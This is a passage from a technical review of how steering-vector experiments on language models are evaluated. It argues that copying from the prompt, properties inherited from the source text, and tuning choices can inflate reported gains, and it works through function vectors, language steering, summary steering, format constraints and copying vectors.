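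Another experiment shows how much of the answer can come from the prompt even when the vector is necessary. For each function vector, Todd and colleagues built a substitute that favoured the same 100 words in the same proportions. For English to French, the substitute scored 4.8%, compared with 44.7% for the real vector. For capitals it scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, although the substitute's results varied widely between runs. Making the names of capitals more likely in general seems to be enough to produce many correct answers when the prompt already names the country. The substitute is a stricter control than a random vector, which would be unlikely to favour capital cities.

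In some of the 34 additional tasks, the correct answer is part of the prompt, such as the first item in a list or the name of a person in a sentence. These tasks require copying, and the vector has to steer the model toward the right item to copy. A model that repeated a random item from a list of three would be right a third of the time. With the vectors added, GPT-J averaged 46.1% on the additional tasks with zero-shot prompts. This figure comes without an unsteered average for comparison, so readers have to check the plots for individual tasks to see how much the vectors helped.

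### Twelve tasks with a question in every prompt

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) ran a larger test with 12 tasks and 6 models. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base version and one trained to follow instructions. The steering vectors were differences of means. Nadaf ran each model on 15 prompts that included five worked examples and on the same 15 prompts without examples, then subtracted the average activation without examples from the average with them.

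Unlike Todd and colleagues' prompts, these all name the task, as in "The capital of {X} is" or "What is the past tense of {X}?", so the model can often answer without examples or a vector. The instruction-trained Mistral formed plurals correctly 83% of the time without steering and 98% with it, so the second figure alone would greatly overstate the vector's effect.

Steering raised average accuracy across the tasks by 0.25 to 0.41 over zero-shot, depending on the model. The base version of Mistral gained the least, rising from 0.19 to 0.44, and the instruction-trained version of Llama gained the most, rising from 0.27 to 0.68. These figures are also graded *measured*.

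The gains are probably somewhat too high because of how Nadaf chose the settings. For each task and prompt wording, the steered figure is the best result over all the layers and strengths tried, while the zero-shot figure had no such search. Suppose a model is right on 20% of 50 test words, and a disturbance changes which words it gets right without improving the rate. The best of 100 independent disturbances would score about 34% by chance. Results from real settings are far from independent, so the bias should be smaller, but averaging over the eight wordings doesn't remove it because each of the eight figures is a maximum.

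Nadaf reports that steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy (0 to 1%), but the search also makes this result less informative. If the search includes a few settings that barely affect the model, the best setting can hardly fall below the baseline. Choosing the layer and strength on words not used in the test would give a fairer estimate of both the gain and the damage.

### What a correlation with the baseline can show

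Across the 12 tasks, zero-shot accuracy correlated strongly with steered accuracy, with coefficients between 0.72 and 0.87 depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has instead of adding new ones. That may be right, but part of the correlation arises because steered accuracy equals zero-shot accuracy plus the gain. Steered accuracy would therefore tend to rise with zero-shot accuracy even if the gain were unrelated to it.

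Comparing the baseline with the gain avoids this overlap. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is 0.36 for the base version of Llama and almost exactly zero for the instruction-trained version. With 12 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results are little evidence that the vectors did more for tasks the model could already do. This comparison has its own weakness, because a task that starts at 83% can gain at most 17 points.

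Neither correlation measures copying. A task with a high baseline and high steered accuracy would strengthen the first correlation, whether the model knew how to do the task or many of the answers simply matched their queries. In plurals, where the baseline was often high, the answer almost always differs from the query, so knowledge is a much more likely explanation than copying. The first correlation also compares whole tasks, so it can't show whether the model got the same words right with and without steering.

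Individual tasks are more informative. Steering raised the instruction-trained Mistral's accuracy on antonyms from 2% to 78%, and the instruction-trained Llama's accuracy on capitals from 14% to 92%. These baselines are far too low to explain the steered results, whatever produced them. The vector itself might still cause copying. To rule this out, an evaluator could score the query words as if they were answers, as in the calculation for country names.

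### Capital letters and first letters

Nadaf recorded predictions for each task before running the models, and expected two tasks that involve individual letters to be nearly impossible to steer. The predicted accuracy was 0 to 0.05 for writing a word in all capitals and 0.05 to 0.20 for naming a word's first letter. The measured accuracies, averaged over the six models, were 0.47 and 0.63, respectively.

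| Model | Capitalise: none / five examples / steered | First letter: none / five examples / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.07 / 0.86 / 0.41 | 0.17 / 0.26 / 0.36 |
| Llama, instruction-trained | 0.23 / 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.38 / 0.78 |
| Gemma, base | 0.06 / 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.36 / 0.61 |
| Gemma, instruction-trained | 0.40 / 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.41 / 0.15 / 0.75 |
| Mistral, base | 0.01 / 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.43 / 0.57 |
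| Mistral, instruction-trained | 0.03 / 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.30 / 0.72 |

The capitalisation result is hard to attribute to copying. The scorer was case-sensitive, so repeating "apple" would not count as "APPLE". Llama and Gemma also did very well after five examples, which shows that they had the ability and that Nadaf's prediction underestimated it. Mistral failed with both examples and steering. Its vocabulary is much smaller than the others', so words in capitals may have needed more than the five tokens allowed per answer.

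The first-letter result is much less secure. The scorer accepted any output of up to three tokens that contained the correct letter anywhere, apparently in upper or lower case. A model that repeated "apple" would therefore pass, because "apple" contains an A. Under this rule, copying the input passes for every word in the list, so the input-copy baseline is 100%.

An unrelated answer could also pass by accident. The letter C makes up roughly 3% of English text, so ten letters of ordinary prose include a C about a quarter of the time, which is close to several of the zero-shot scores in the table. Such accidents might also explain why five examples lowered Gemma's score, since a short answer with one wrong letter is less likely to contain the right one than a few words of prose.

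Other figures from the same study suggest that the rule was too generous. Nadaf used the logit lens, which passes a hidden state through the model's output layer to rank the possible next tokens. For the instruction-trained Llama without steering, the correct letter ranked in the top ten for only 4.7% of words, even at the best layer. But 27% of the model's unsteered outputs counted as correct. Some of these may have been proper answers with a quotation mark before the letter, and others may have contained the letter by chance.

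This also affects one of the study's main findings. Nadaf argues that steering can succeed when the logit lens can't decode the answer from the hidden states, and the largest gap, 0.91, comes from this task and this model. The gap is between a lenient score for the steered text and a strict score for a single token, so some of it could be due to scoring.

The vectors may still have worked. On the base version of Llama, Nadaf found that they mostly favoured single-character tokens, which are the right kind of answer, but not the specific correct letters. An output of three different letters would also have three chances to include the right one. Accepting only the correct letter as the entire answer would show how much of the improvement remained.

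### Changing the output language

Tests of output language usually give the model an English prompt and steer it towards another language. A copied prompt is in English and counts as a failure, so copying cannot inflate the share of outputs in the target language.

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, used this design to steer two Gemma-2 models towards Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. They worked with sparse autoencoders, the networks described earlier that break a hidden state into many features. For each language, they ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model and calculated how much more active each feature was on the translations. They selected the features with the largest differences and added the difference to the feature's activity while the model wrote:

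z′ = z + Δ

Here z is the activity of one feature and Δ is its average difference between the two languages. They translated only this change back into the hidden state and left the rest unchanged, which in effect added a multiple of one fixed direction, as in ordinary steering. This also avoids the reconstruction errors that lowered accuracy in the tense experiment.

By changing one feature at one layer, Chou and colleagues got up to 90% of outputs in the target language, as measured by the automatic classifier FastText. Given the prompt "Artificial intelligence is important because", the unsteered model continued in English, and the steered model continued in each of the four target languages. This example is good evidence that the features carry information about specific languages, because a disturbance that merely stopped the model from writing English would not explain why one feature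 produced Japanese and another Spanish. Copying from the prompt cannot explain the language score as long as the prompts contain no text in the target language.

The second measure has the opposite problem. Chou and colleagues checked whether the meaning was preserved using LaBSE, a model that represents sentences as vectors and places translations close together. As with other preservation metrics, an output that copies the English input scores highest if that input is the reference.

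One way to prevent this is to make the semantic score depend on the language. An output in the target language keeps its similarity score, and any other output gets zero. Suppose the target is French and each vector in this invented example is tested on 100 English sentences that the model tends to repeat. Each French output has a similarity of 0.7 with its source, and every other output is an exact English copy:

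| | French outputs | Average similarity | Average with zero for the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Weak vector | 20 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Strong vector | 80 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The plain average ranks the three in the wrong order, and the language-dependent score reverses that order. But the language-dependent score combines two failures, output in the wrong language and low similarity. A score of 0.56 could also come from a vector that always produced French with a similarity of only 0.56. Reporting the share of outputs in the target language and their average similarity separately distinguishes the two cases.

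A high similarity score does not fully establish what the model preserved. Chou and colleagues' unsteered continuation says that artificial intelligence can help people solve problems and find cures for diseases. Their Spanish continuation says that artificial intelligence is the intelligence human beings have and that no other animal can have it. The two share a topic, but the second is not a translation of the first. On an open prompt like this, similarity mostly shows whether the model kept to the topic. If the evaluator includes the English prompt in both texts, the shared opening will raise the similarity.

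### When the prompt already contains the target language

The language-dependent score fails if the input is already in the target language. A French sentence copied word for word is in French and keeps its exact meaning, so it gets full marks on both measures. Questions in French have this problem when the vector steers towards French.

Mixed prompts are harder to classify. An English instruction might include a French quotation, a French product name, or two examples answered in French, and the model might then continue in French even without a steering vector. Sorting prompts by their main language would miss this, but running the same prompts without steering would reveal it.

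The model's own output can have a similar effect. When Todd and colleagues added their English-to-French vector to a sentence about looking up the word "knight", GPT-J supplied "chevalier" and then wrote another sentence in French. They had extracted the vector from single-word translations, so they took the extra French as a sign that the vector had captured more than the original task. But the first French word may have made further French more likely, with or without the vector. They added the vector at every step, so the example can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing the vector after the first French word would show how much of the later French depends on it.

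The language of a short output can be hard to identify because a name or number may look the same in several languages. "Paris, 1889" is written the same way in English, French and German, so a classifier can't reliably identify the language. An evaluator could exclude answers with too little text to identify, as long as the same rule applies to steered and unsteered runs.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering output language, scores each method by the harmonic mean of language control and relevance to the question. Difference-of-means steering scored 84.5%, compared with 67.7% and 67.3% for prompting. A harmonic mean of 84.5% requires both parts to be at least 73%, so a model that mostly repeated questions in the wrong language couldn't reach it.

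The lead of about 17 points is over a prompt that asks for French, which is itself a way to get French, so it doesn't measure the vector's gain over an unsteered model. *LangFIR* (2026), another study of language steering, includes results without steering, which allow that comparison.

Some methods also try to weaken the source language directly. *ReCoVeR* (2025) subtracts a vector for the source language and adds one for the target. This could help when the model keeps returning to English because the prompt is in English, although the similar subtraction in the tense experiments did not help. But if the prompt contains some French, subtracting English might be enough to make the model continue in French, and the evaluation would then credit the French vector for a language that the prompt supplied. Running the subtraction alone as an additional control would show how often this happens.

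## Summaries and formatted answers that inherit the prompt's properties

A response can inherit properties of its prompt without repeating the text, which is a weaker form of copying. A summary can be negative because its source is negative, even if the two have no sentence in common. It usually keeps the source's topic too, and may keep some of the difficult vocabulary. An answer can also take its layout from the question. For example, a request for an itinerary tends to produce a day-by-day list, even if it doesn't ask for one.

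A faithful summary needs some of this inheritance, so an evaluator has to measure it instead of forbidding it. One way is to score each article as well as its summary and fit a straight line:

summary score = a + b × article score

For sentiment, the slope b shows how closely the summaries follow their sources, and the intercept a shows which way the model leans on a neutral article. Fitting the line with and without steering would show whether a vector makes every summary a little more positive, which raises a, or makes every summary equally positive whatever the article says, which also brings b close to zero.

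### What steering adds to a summary

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. The final version of the paper appeared in 2026. They used three datasets:

- **SAMSum** has about 16,000 short dialogues in the style of a messaging app. The models summarised each in one sentence.
- **NEWTS** has 3,000 news articles, each with two human summaries that focus on different topics in the article. The models wrote three sentences.
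- **arXiv** has scientific papers, with an average length of about 6,000 tokens. The models wrote ten sentences.

Braun and colleagues computed each vector as a difference of means. For sentiment, readability and toxicity, they used 100 pairs of short texts for each vector, which differed mainly in the target property and did not come from the articles. They tested 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 articles, at eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5. Because one of these strengths is zero, the study is in the *measured* grade.

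These are the average scores for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, on the news articles:

| Property | −2 | −1 | No steering | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| US school grade (lower is simpler) | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

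The paper's summary of these results averages two readability scores, but a higher number means easier text on one and harder text on the other, so the table here uses only the school grade.

Topic is the clearest case of inheritance. The score depends mainly on how many words in the summary belong to a given topic, which is one of the article's two main topics, so any reasonable summary will contain some of those words. The unsteered score is 0.14, which is seven eighths of the score of 0.16 at a steering strength of 1 and more than half of the score at a strength of 2.

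Steering away from the topic gives better evidence that the vector works, because a summary that only followed its source would keep the topic. The score fell to 0.10 at a steering strength of −1 and much further at −2, but broken text also contains fewer topic words, so the result at −1 is safer evidence.

Each NEWTS article has two topics, so an evaluator could steer one summary of it towards the first topic and another towards the second, then score both summaries on both topics. Both summaries would inherit the same things from the article, so the difference between their scores would come from the vectors. This test is better than steering towards a topic that the article doesn't mention. A summary couldn't inherit that topic from the article, but it would have to be unfaithful to succeed.

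Individual summaries written without steering aren't neutral, even though their average sentiment, −0.08, is close to zero. Braun and colleagues describe similar results for a larger Llama model as neutral. The paper gives a spread of 0.5 around the −0.08 average but doesn't define it. This spread is far too large to be a standard error for 250 scores between −1 and 1, so it must describe how much scores vary between summaries. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, about four in ten unsteered summaries would already count as positive.

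At a strength of 2, the average is 0.79 and the spread falls to 0.1. Almost every summary is strongly positive, so there is little room for differences between articles to show. In the straight line above, b has probably fallen close to zero. Part of the narrowing could come from the scale, since scores near 1 have to bunch together.

Toxicity is the one property that the summaries can inherit almost none of from the articles. The unsteered score is 0.00, so any increase comes from the vector. This floor also makes it impossible to test steering away from toxicity, because a vector with no effect would still score a perfect 0.00 on these articles. Braun and colleagues say that the floor prevented them from measuring a change.

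For topic, sentiment and readability, the effects of inheritance and the model's default habits can't be separated in the no-steering column, because the study doesn't report scores for the articles. Scoring the first three sentences of each news article, a common baseline in summarisation research, would help to separate them. If those sentences were at grade 12.6, like the summaries, the difficulty would probably come from the source, whereas if they were at grade 9, the model would be making the text harder by itself.

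### Simple summaries that were already simple

Braun and colleagues also asked another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge 250 summaries at each strength of the readability vector. It rated simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency from 0 to 1:

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
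| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Steering raised the summaries' simplicity score from 0.80 to 0.94, so most of the final score was not due to steering. The gain was 0.14 out of a possible 0.20. In the other direction, where the score had more room to move, the same steering strength changed it by 0.39. The vector may be equally strong in both directions, and the difference may only reflect the unsteered model's starting score.

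The table also shows that raising the strength from 0.5 to 1.5 left simplicity unchanged but reduced fluency from 0.99 to 0.69.

The no-steering baseline also has to use the same prompt as the steered outputs. In one experiment, Braun and colleagues combined steering with instructions, such as a request to emphasise positive outcomes. They used the encouraging instruction at every positive strength, the discouraging one at every negative strength, and the neutral prompt at zero. With Gemma 12B, the combination moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5.

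The jump between zero and 0.5 therefore includes the whole effect of changing the instruction, which can be large. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the encouraging instruction alone raised sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, more than the vector did at a strength of 1. Braun and colleagues separately report results for instructions without steering, which are the right baseline for combining instructions with steering.

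In another experiment, they skipped the vector at any token where the hidden state already lay further along the steering direction than the average training text with the property. This damaged the text less, but it usually weakened the effect too. For Gemma 4B on news articles, the effect on sentiment was 0.12 smaller than when the vector was applied at every token. Some of the ordinary vector's effect must therefore come from tokens where the hidden state already seemed to match the target.

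### When the source and the vector disagree

When a model summarizes a negative article while being steered toward positive sentiment, it can select the few hopeful details, choose warmer words, or make something up. In one example, the unsteered summary says that critics on social media forced the airline Finnair to backtrack on its claim that it didn't fly over Ukraine. At a steering strength of 1.5, the summary says that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A sentiment classifier would score the steered summary as a success, although it reverses what the unsteered summary reported.

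Braun and colleagues found that strong steering damaged the summaries. The models first invented facts that suited the target property, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. They report that the summaries generally broke down at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, but the strength at which damage began depended on the property and the model. Toxicity steering seriously damaged the summaries above 1, and in the readability results fluency had already dropped at 1.5.

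To measure the invented facts, people checked 25 summaries at each of three strengths for statements that contradicted the source. With sentiment steering, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had 10 contradictions at −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, compared with 4 without steering. The 8-billion-parameter model had 3 and 4, compared with 1. Both models had more contradictions when steered in either direction, but with only 25 summaries at each strength, the individual differences could easily be due to chance. Since the smaller model had 4 contradictions without steering, 4 of its 9 at 1.5 could have occurred without the vector.

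These averages may understate how often steering causes errors on articles that aren't already positive. A summary of a positive article can sound positive without invented good news, so including these articles lowers the average error rate, just as including already-matching items lowers the average gain from steering. Suppose half the articles are positive and steering adds no contradictions to their summaries. The overall increase from 4 to 9 in 25 is 20 percentage points, but the increase would be 40 points for the articles that don't match the vector. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether steering is safe on some articles and very unsafe on others.

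Comparisons with human summaries can't settle this. Braun and colleagues compared the generated summaries with human references using word overlap and BERTScore. In the readability results, BERTScore was highest, at 0.60, without steering. This partly reflects damage at high steering strengths. But the human summaries also take their tone and difficulty from the article, so a summary steered to change either will tend to match them less well, even if all its facts are correct.

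### Traits that did not carry over to summaries and emails

Inheritance might also make a vector appear to fail. This possibility arises in an experiment by Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as emojis, rhetorical questions, a formal tone and headers. They built each vector from answers to short questions like "How important is exercise for health?", with and without the trait. They then used the vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

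Trait scores on the short questions did not reliably predict scores on the summaries and emails. Many traits scored much lower on the new tasks, especially on summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet scored considerably higher than on the questions.

The source text and the task could explain some of this. PLUME pairs each trait with one kind of source. The tweet-style summaries are of forum posts, which are often informal, and summaries are short anyway. An unsteered summary might therefore look more like a tweet than an unsteered answer to a question about exercise would. Headers could show the reverse effect, because a chat model often divides a long answer into sections by default but has little reason to do so in a short summary.

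Subbiah and colleagues report no unsteered scores for the summaries and emails, so the explanation remains untested. An invented example shows what those scores could reveal:

| Trait | Questions: unsteered → steered | Summaries: unsteered → steered | Change in steered score | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 50 → 80 | 5 → 35 | −45 | 0 |
| Tweet style | 5 → 20 | 40 → 55 | +35 | 0 |

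Here each vector adds exactly as much to the score on summaries as on questions, although the steered scores alone make it look as if one nearly stopped working and the other improved. The real vectors may well have lost some of their effect, and comparing gains, as suggested earlier for altered prompts, would show how much.

Checking whether an output inherits a trait from its source is especially important for some pairings in the benchmark. The benchmark pairs "sharply critical" with emails based on reviews of academic papers, which are often already critical, and "intensely emotional" with personal problems from a forum. Testing each trait on several kinds of source would show how much of its score comes from the pairing. If the same vector made emails about a neutral text equally critical, the paper reviews would not be responsible.

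Scores could also fall between tasks for two other reasons, even if nothing were inherited. First, Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each trait by trying many settings on five of the short questions and keeping the best, and any luck in that choice wouldn't carry over to a new task. Second, the two tasks used different judges. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A difference between the judges could look like a difference in steering. Subbiah and colleagues say that performance depends heavily on both the task and the judge.

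Under the grades used here, inheritance in the summary and email results is *possible by design*. When the study combines several vectors, it uses "baseline" to mean the score with one steering vector, not the score without steering.

### Format constraints after the instruction is gone

Instructions about format are easier to study because an experimenter can remove them from the prompt. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested format instructions on four models (Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2). They used 163 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, a dataset of prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as writing in lowercase, avoiding commas or answering in JSON.

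For each constraint, they collected pairs of prompts that were the same except for the instruction. They averaged the difference in the hidden states at the last token and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u. They then compared four conditions:

| | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction removed | About 10% | About 30% |
| Instruction present | 60% to 90%, depending on the model | Noticeably higher in two of the four models |

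The comparison in the top row best isolates the vector's effect. Steering tripled the success rate, but roughly a third of the steered successes could have occurred without it. The gain of about 20 points implies a flip rate of at least 22%. With the paired test described earlier, Stolfo and colleagues found a significant improvement in all four models.

They explain the 10% by saying that models sometimes meet a constraint by accident. For example, a model that rephrases one short sentence may not need a comma. The 10% is an average over very different constraints. Few ordinary answers are entirely lowercase or in JSON, but many short answers have no commas.

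The bottom row is much weaker evidence about the vector by itself because the prompt already asks for the target property. The increases there show only that a vector can help a model follow an instruction it would sometimes ignore.

The capitalisation results are particularly convincing because the prompts use ordinary capitalisation, so a model that copied their style would have failed. Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model wrote in all capitals or all lowercase more often when steered without an instruction than when given an explicit instruction without steering.

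The way Stolfo and colleagues set the steering strength also limits the credit that inheritance can give a vector. For format constraints, they calculated it separately for each hidden state h:

α = (average of h · u on prompts with the instruction) − (present h · u)

The dot product h · u measures how far the hidden state already lies along the direction. If the dot product equals the average for prompts with the instruction, α is zero and the method adds nothing. If it is higher, α is negative and the method pushes the hidden state back toward that average. Recording α for every prompt would show which successes occurred with hardly any steering.

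Stolfo and colleagues left steering off for any constraint where no layer improved on the unsteered model in a preliminary test. With Phi-3 and no instructions in the prompt, this happened for five of the twelve format constraints other than language, including JSON and titles. Any successes on those five count toward the steered average but come entirely from the unsteered model. The paired comparison correctly shows no gain for these constraints, since the two outputs are the same. But including them makes the average gain understate the vectors' effect where the researchers used them.

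Removing an instruction doesn't always remove every clue about format. Stolfo and colleagues had GPT-4o delete only IFEval's listed constraints from the prompts, and one edited prompt still asks for a story about a film character "in list format". The researchers used it to test steering towards capital letters. The model wrote a numbered list even without steering, and the vector only added the capitals. If the target had been a list, the output alone would not have shown whether the list came from the prompt or the vector.

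Another prompt, used as an example for GPT-4o, still contains a request for an itinerary "in a Shakespearean style" after the ban on commas is removed. The kind of text can also imply a format, as with a limerick or a rubric. The printed examples don't show how common such clues are, but the no-steering run uses the same prompts, so the clues raise its 10% as well as the 30% with steering. They could exaggerate the gain only if a vector worked better on prompts that already contained clues to its target.

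### Short answers and borrowed words

Stolfo and colleagues built a steering vector from instructions to be brief. On prompts with no length instruction, increasing the vector's strength made Phi-3's answers shorter. When asked for a film plot, the model wrote 324 words without steering, 81 at a strength of 20, and 23 at a strength of 40. The unsteered answer gives a clear baseline for this comparison.

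They measured accuracy only with the instruction present, asking for at most one, two, three, four or five sentences, so we don't know how often answers would have met these limits with neither instruction nor steering. Steering improved accuracy at all five limits. But they used the same vector at the same strength each time, so the result shows that the vector shortened the answers, not that it carried information about the limit. Answers that are naturally short would also meet every limit without the instruction or steering.

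A model can also succeed by using words from the question. An answer about fish will probably contain the word "fish", so a test that steers the model to include it may have a high baseline. Stolfo and colleagues note that related words are easier to include than unrelated ones. They plot the results without instruction or steering but don't print the percentages. They mark none of the improvements in word inclusion as significant at the 1% level, with or without an instruction. The test had only 86 prompts, and any words the models already included would have left less room for improvement.

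The questions used to choose the steering settings had the same weakness. GPT-4o wrote 276 pairs, each with a question and a word likely to appear in its answer. Because the model may include the word without steering, the pairs are poor for tuning word inclusion, though they are good for tuning word exclusion, where inheriting the question's topic makes the task harder.

Exclusion also produced clearer results. Without an instruction, steering significantly reduced unwanted words in both models tested. In one printed example with an instruction, the user asks for the "steps" of a procedure and forbids the word "step". The unsteered model writes "By following these steps", while the steered model writes "By following this comprehensive guide". Copying can't explain this success, because the steered model avoided a word that the question used twice.

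Stolfo and colleagues had to abandon their first method to get this result. They had built exclusion vectors from instructions such as "ensure the word *fish* does not appear in the answer" and added them to the hidden states, but the forbidden word was often among the tokens these vectors promoted most. The word usually appeared only in the prompts with the instruction, so the difference between prompts with and without it captured the mention as well as the ban. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better.

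## Interventions that themselves make a model copy

In the cases so far, the prompt caused the copying, so the unsteered model copied too and a no-steering baseline could detect it. That baseline fails when the intervention itself makes the model copy more. If the copied text has the target property, the steered model will score higher than the unsteered one. The vector will have caused this real difference by making the model copy more, rather than by adding the property.

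### How a copying vector beats the baseline

Suppose a prompt shows the model a sentence and asks for a sentence about the same event. The model sometimes repeats its input and sometimes writes something new. Let c be the share of outputs that are exact copies, and d the share of the other outputs that are in the past tense by default. As before, p is the share of inputs already in the past tense. If the model copies both kinds of input equally often, then

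success = p × c + (1 − c) × d

If a vector changes only the copying rate, from c₀ to c₁, the gain over the baseline is

gain = (c₁ − c₀) × (p − d)

In a hypothetical test, 90% of the inputs are in the past tense, d is 30%, and the vector raises copying from 40% to 90%. Success rises from 54% to 84%, although the vector contains nothing about tense. The same vector would raise success by 10 points if half the inputs were in the past tense, leave it unchanged if 30% were, and lower it by 15 points if none were.

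Two of the controls described earlier can also miss copying caused by the vector. If subtracting the vector cuts copying from 40% to zero, the retention rate falls from 58% to 30% and the outputs are still proper sentences, so the vector appears to control tense. When the steering strength is varied, copying may increase gradually with alpha, so success would start at the baseline and grow, as it would with a real past-tense vector.

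A researcher could build a copying vector by accident. Nadaf's vectors, for example, came from comparing prompts with and without worked examples. The difference captures whatever the model does when it has examples to follow, which may include copying from the prompt. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also come partly from attention heads that behave like induction heads. Both facts are reasons to check whether the vectors increased copying in the tests, though neither shows that they did.

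### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a vector to make a model copy from its prompt. They studied cases where a passage in the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, so the model can either copy the passage's answer or recall the one it learned.

They wrote contexts for 27 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and continents. Each context contained a wrong answer, but only half of them applied it to the subject of the question. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant context placed the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant one mentioned the Americas in a sentence about seeds for gardeners. The vector is a difference of means:

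v = μ(irrelevant contexts) − μ(relevant contexts)

The same wrong answer appears in both contexts, so the subtraction should remove most of it. The remainder should reflect whether the model uses the context, regardless of its content. Adding v pushes the model towards recall, and subtracting it pushes the model towards copying.

Farahani and colleagues tested each direction separately:

- **From copying to recall.** The context stated the wrong answer as a fact about the subject, and the unsteered models almost never gave the true answer. The researchers added v at a strength of 30 and counted true answers.
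- **From recall to copying.** The context mentioned the wrong answer only in passing, for instance as an entry in some official logs. The researchers used a strength of −3 and counted copies of the wrong answer.

These are the highest rates of exact matches at any layer. The first figure in each pair is for PopQA and the second for EntityQuestions, two sets of factual questions:

| Model | Recall, question first | Copying, question first | Recall, context first | Copying, context first |
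|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% / 53% | 34% / 38% | 54% / 43% | 3% / 3% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% / 74% | 46% / 39% | 70% / 68% | 21% / 31% |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 25% / 36% | 15% / 17% | 52% / 54% | 8% / 10% |

Recall has a higher peak than copying in all 12 comparisons. The paper's discussion gives different figures for some peaks, such as 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA, but recall's peak is still higher.

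Farahani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. By "easier" they mean that it takes a gentler intervention, not that it succeeds more often. They give three reasons, which they illustrate with Gemma on PopQA:

1. Copying needed a strength of 3, while recall needed 30.
2. Inducing copying barely raised perplexity, while restoring recall raised it sharply.
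3. Copying could be induced at the wrong answer in the context, at the subject or at the last token. Recall returned only when they steered at the wrong answer.

The first two reasons are weaker than they look. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction. If 1 was too weak for copying and 3 was too weak for recall, the strengths needed could differ by hardly anything or by a factor of nearly 30. We would also expect a vector ten times as large to do more damage, so the rise in perplexity is not independent evidence. The third reason is better, but the claim that copying is easy is hard to reconcile with the results with the context first, where Gemma copied the wrong answer in at most 3% of cases.

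The prompt may also explain some of the asymmetry. It instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Steering towards recall therefore had to overcome the instruction, while steering towards copying reinforced it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped their results. Repeating the experiment without the instruction would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

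The fact that one vector can increase copying matters more for evaluating other steering vectors than which direction is easier. The vector probably works by redirecting attention, since the model's attention to the wrong answer in the context rose immediately when Farahani and colleagues steered towards copying. A vector that redirects attention in this way will also give the output other properties of the copied text, such as its language. However, this experiment involved names of a few tokens, so it doesn't show how much a vector could increase the copying of whole sentences.

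The experiment also shows that stopping a model from copying doesn't guarantee that it will do what the researcher wants. Steering towards recall at the subject or the last token greatly reduced copying, but the model did not go back to giving the true answers.

### Repetition neurons

Earlier work increased repetition by changing individual neurons. For each of four models, Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the next 30. They called the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons.

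Hiraoka and Inui then took 100 texts without repetition from each model and regenerated them, adding 1.0 to the activity of these neurons from the 51st token onwards. The more neurons they boosted, the more texts became repetitive. Boosting randomly chosen neurons had a smaller effect but also produced many repetitive texts. They suggest that unstable hidden states also contribute to repetition. An increase in copying therefore does not show that a vector encodes copying, because an unrelated disturbance might also increase it.

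One published example is closer to copying a prompt. Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its sentence and then repeated one from before the intervention, "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean." Hiraoka and Inui take this as a sign that the neurons make the model more likely to copy earlier text, not just to produce words that are easy to repeat.

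The unsteered model's output weakens this example a little, because its next sentence was identical to the steered model's and already reused most of an earlier sentence. The two outputs diverged one sentence later, when the steered model copied word for word and fell into a loop while the unsteered model moved on to a new question. Strong interventions also damaged the model more generally, and boosting 500 neurons raised Gemma-2B's perplexity on ordinary text above 100.

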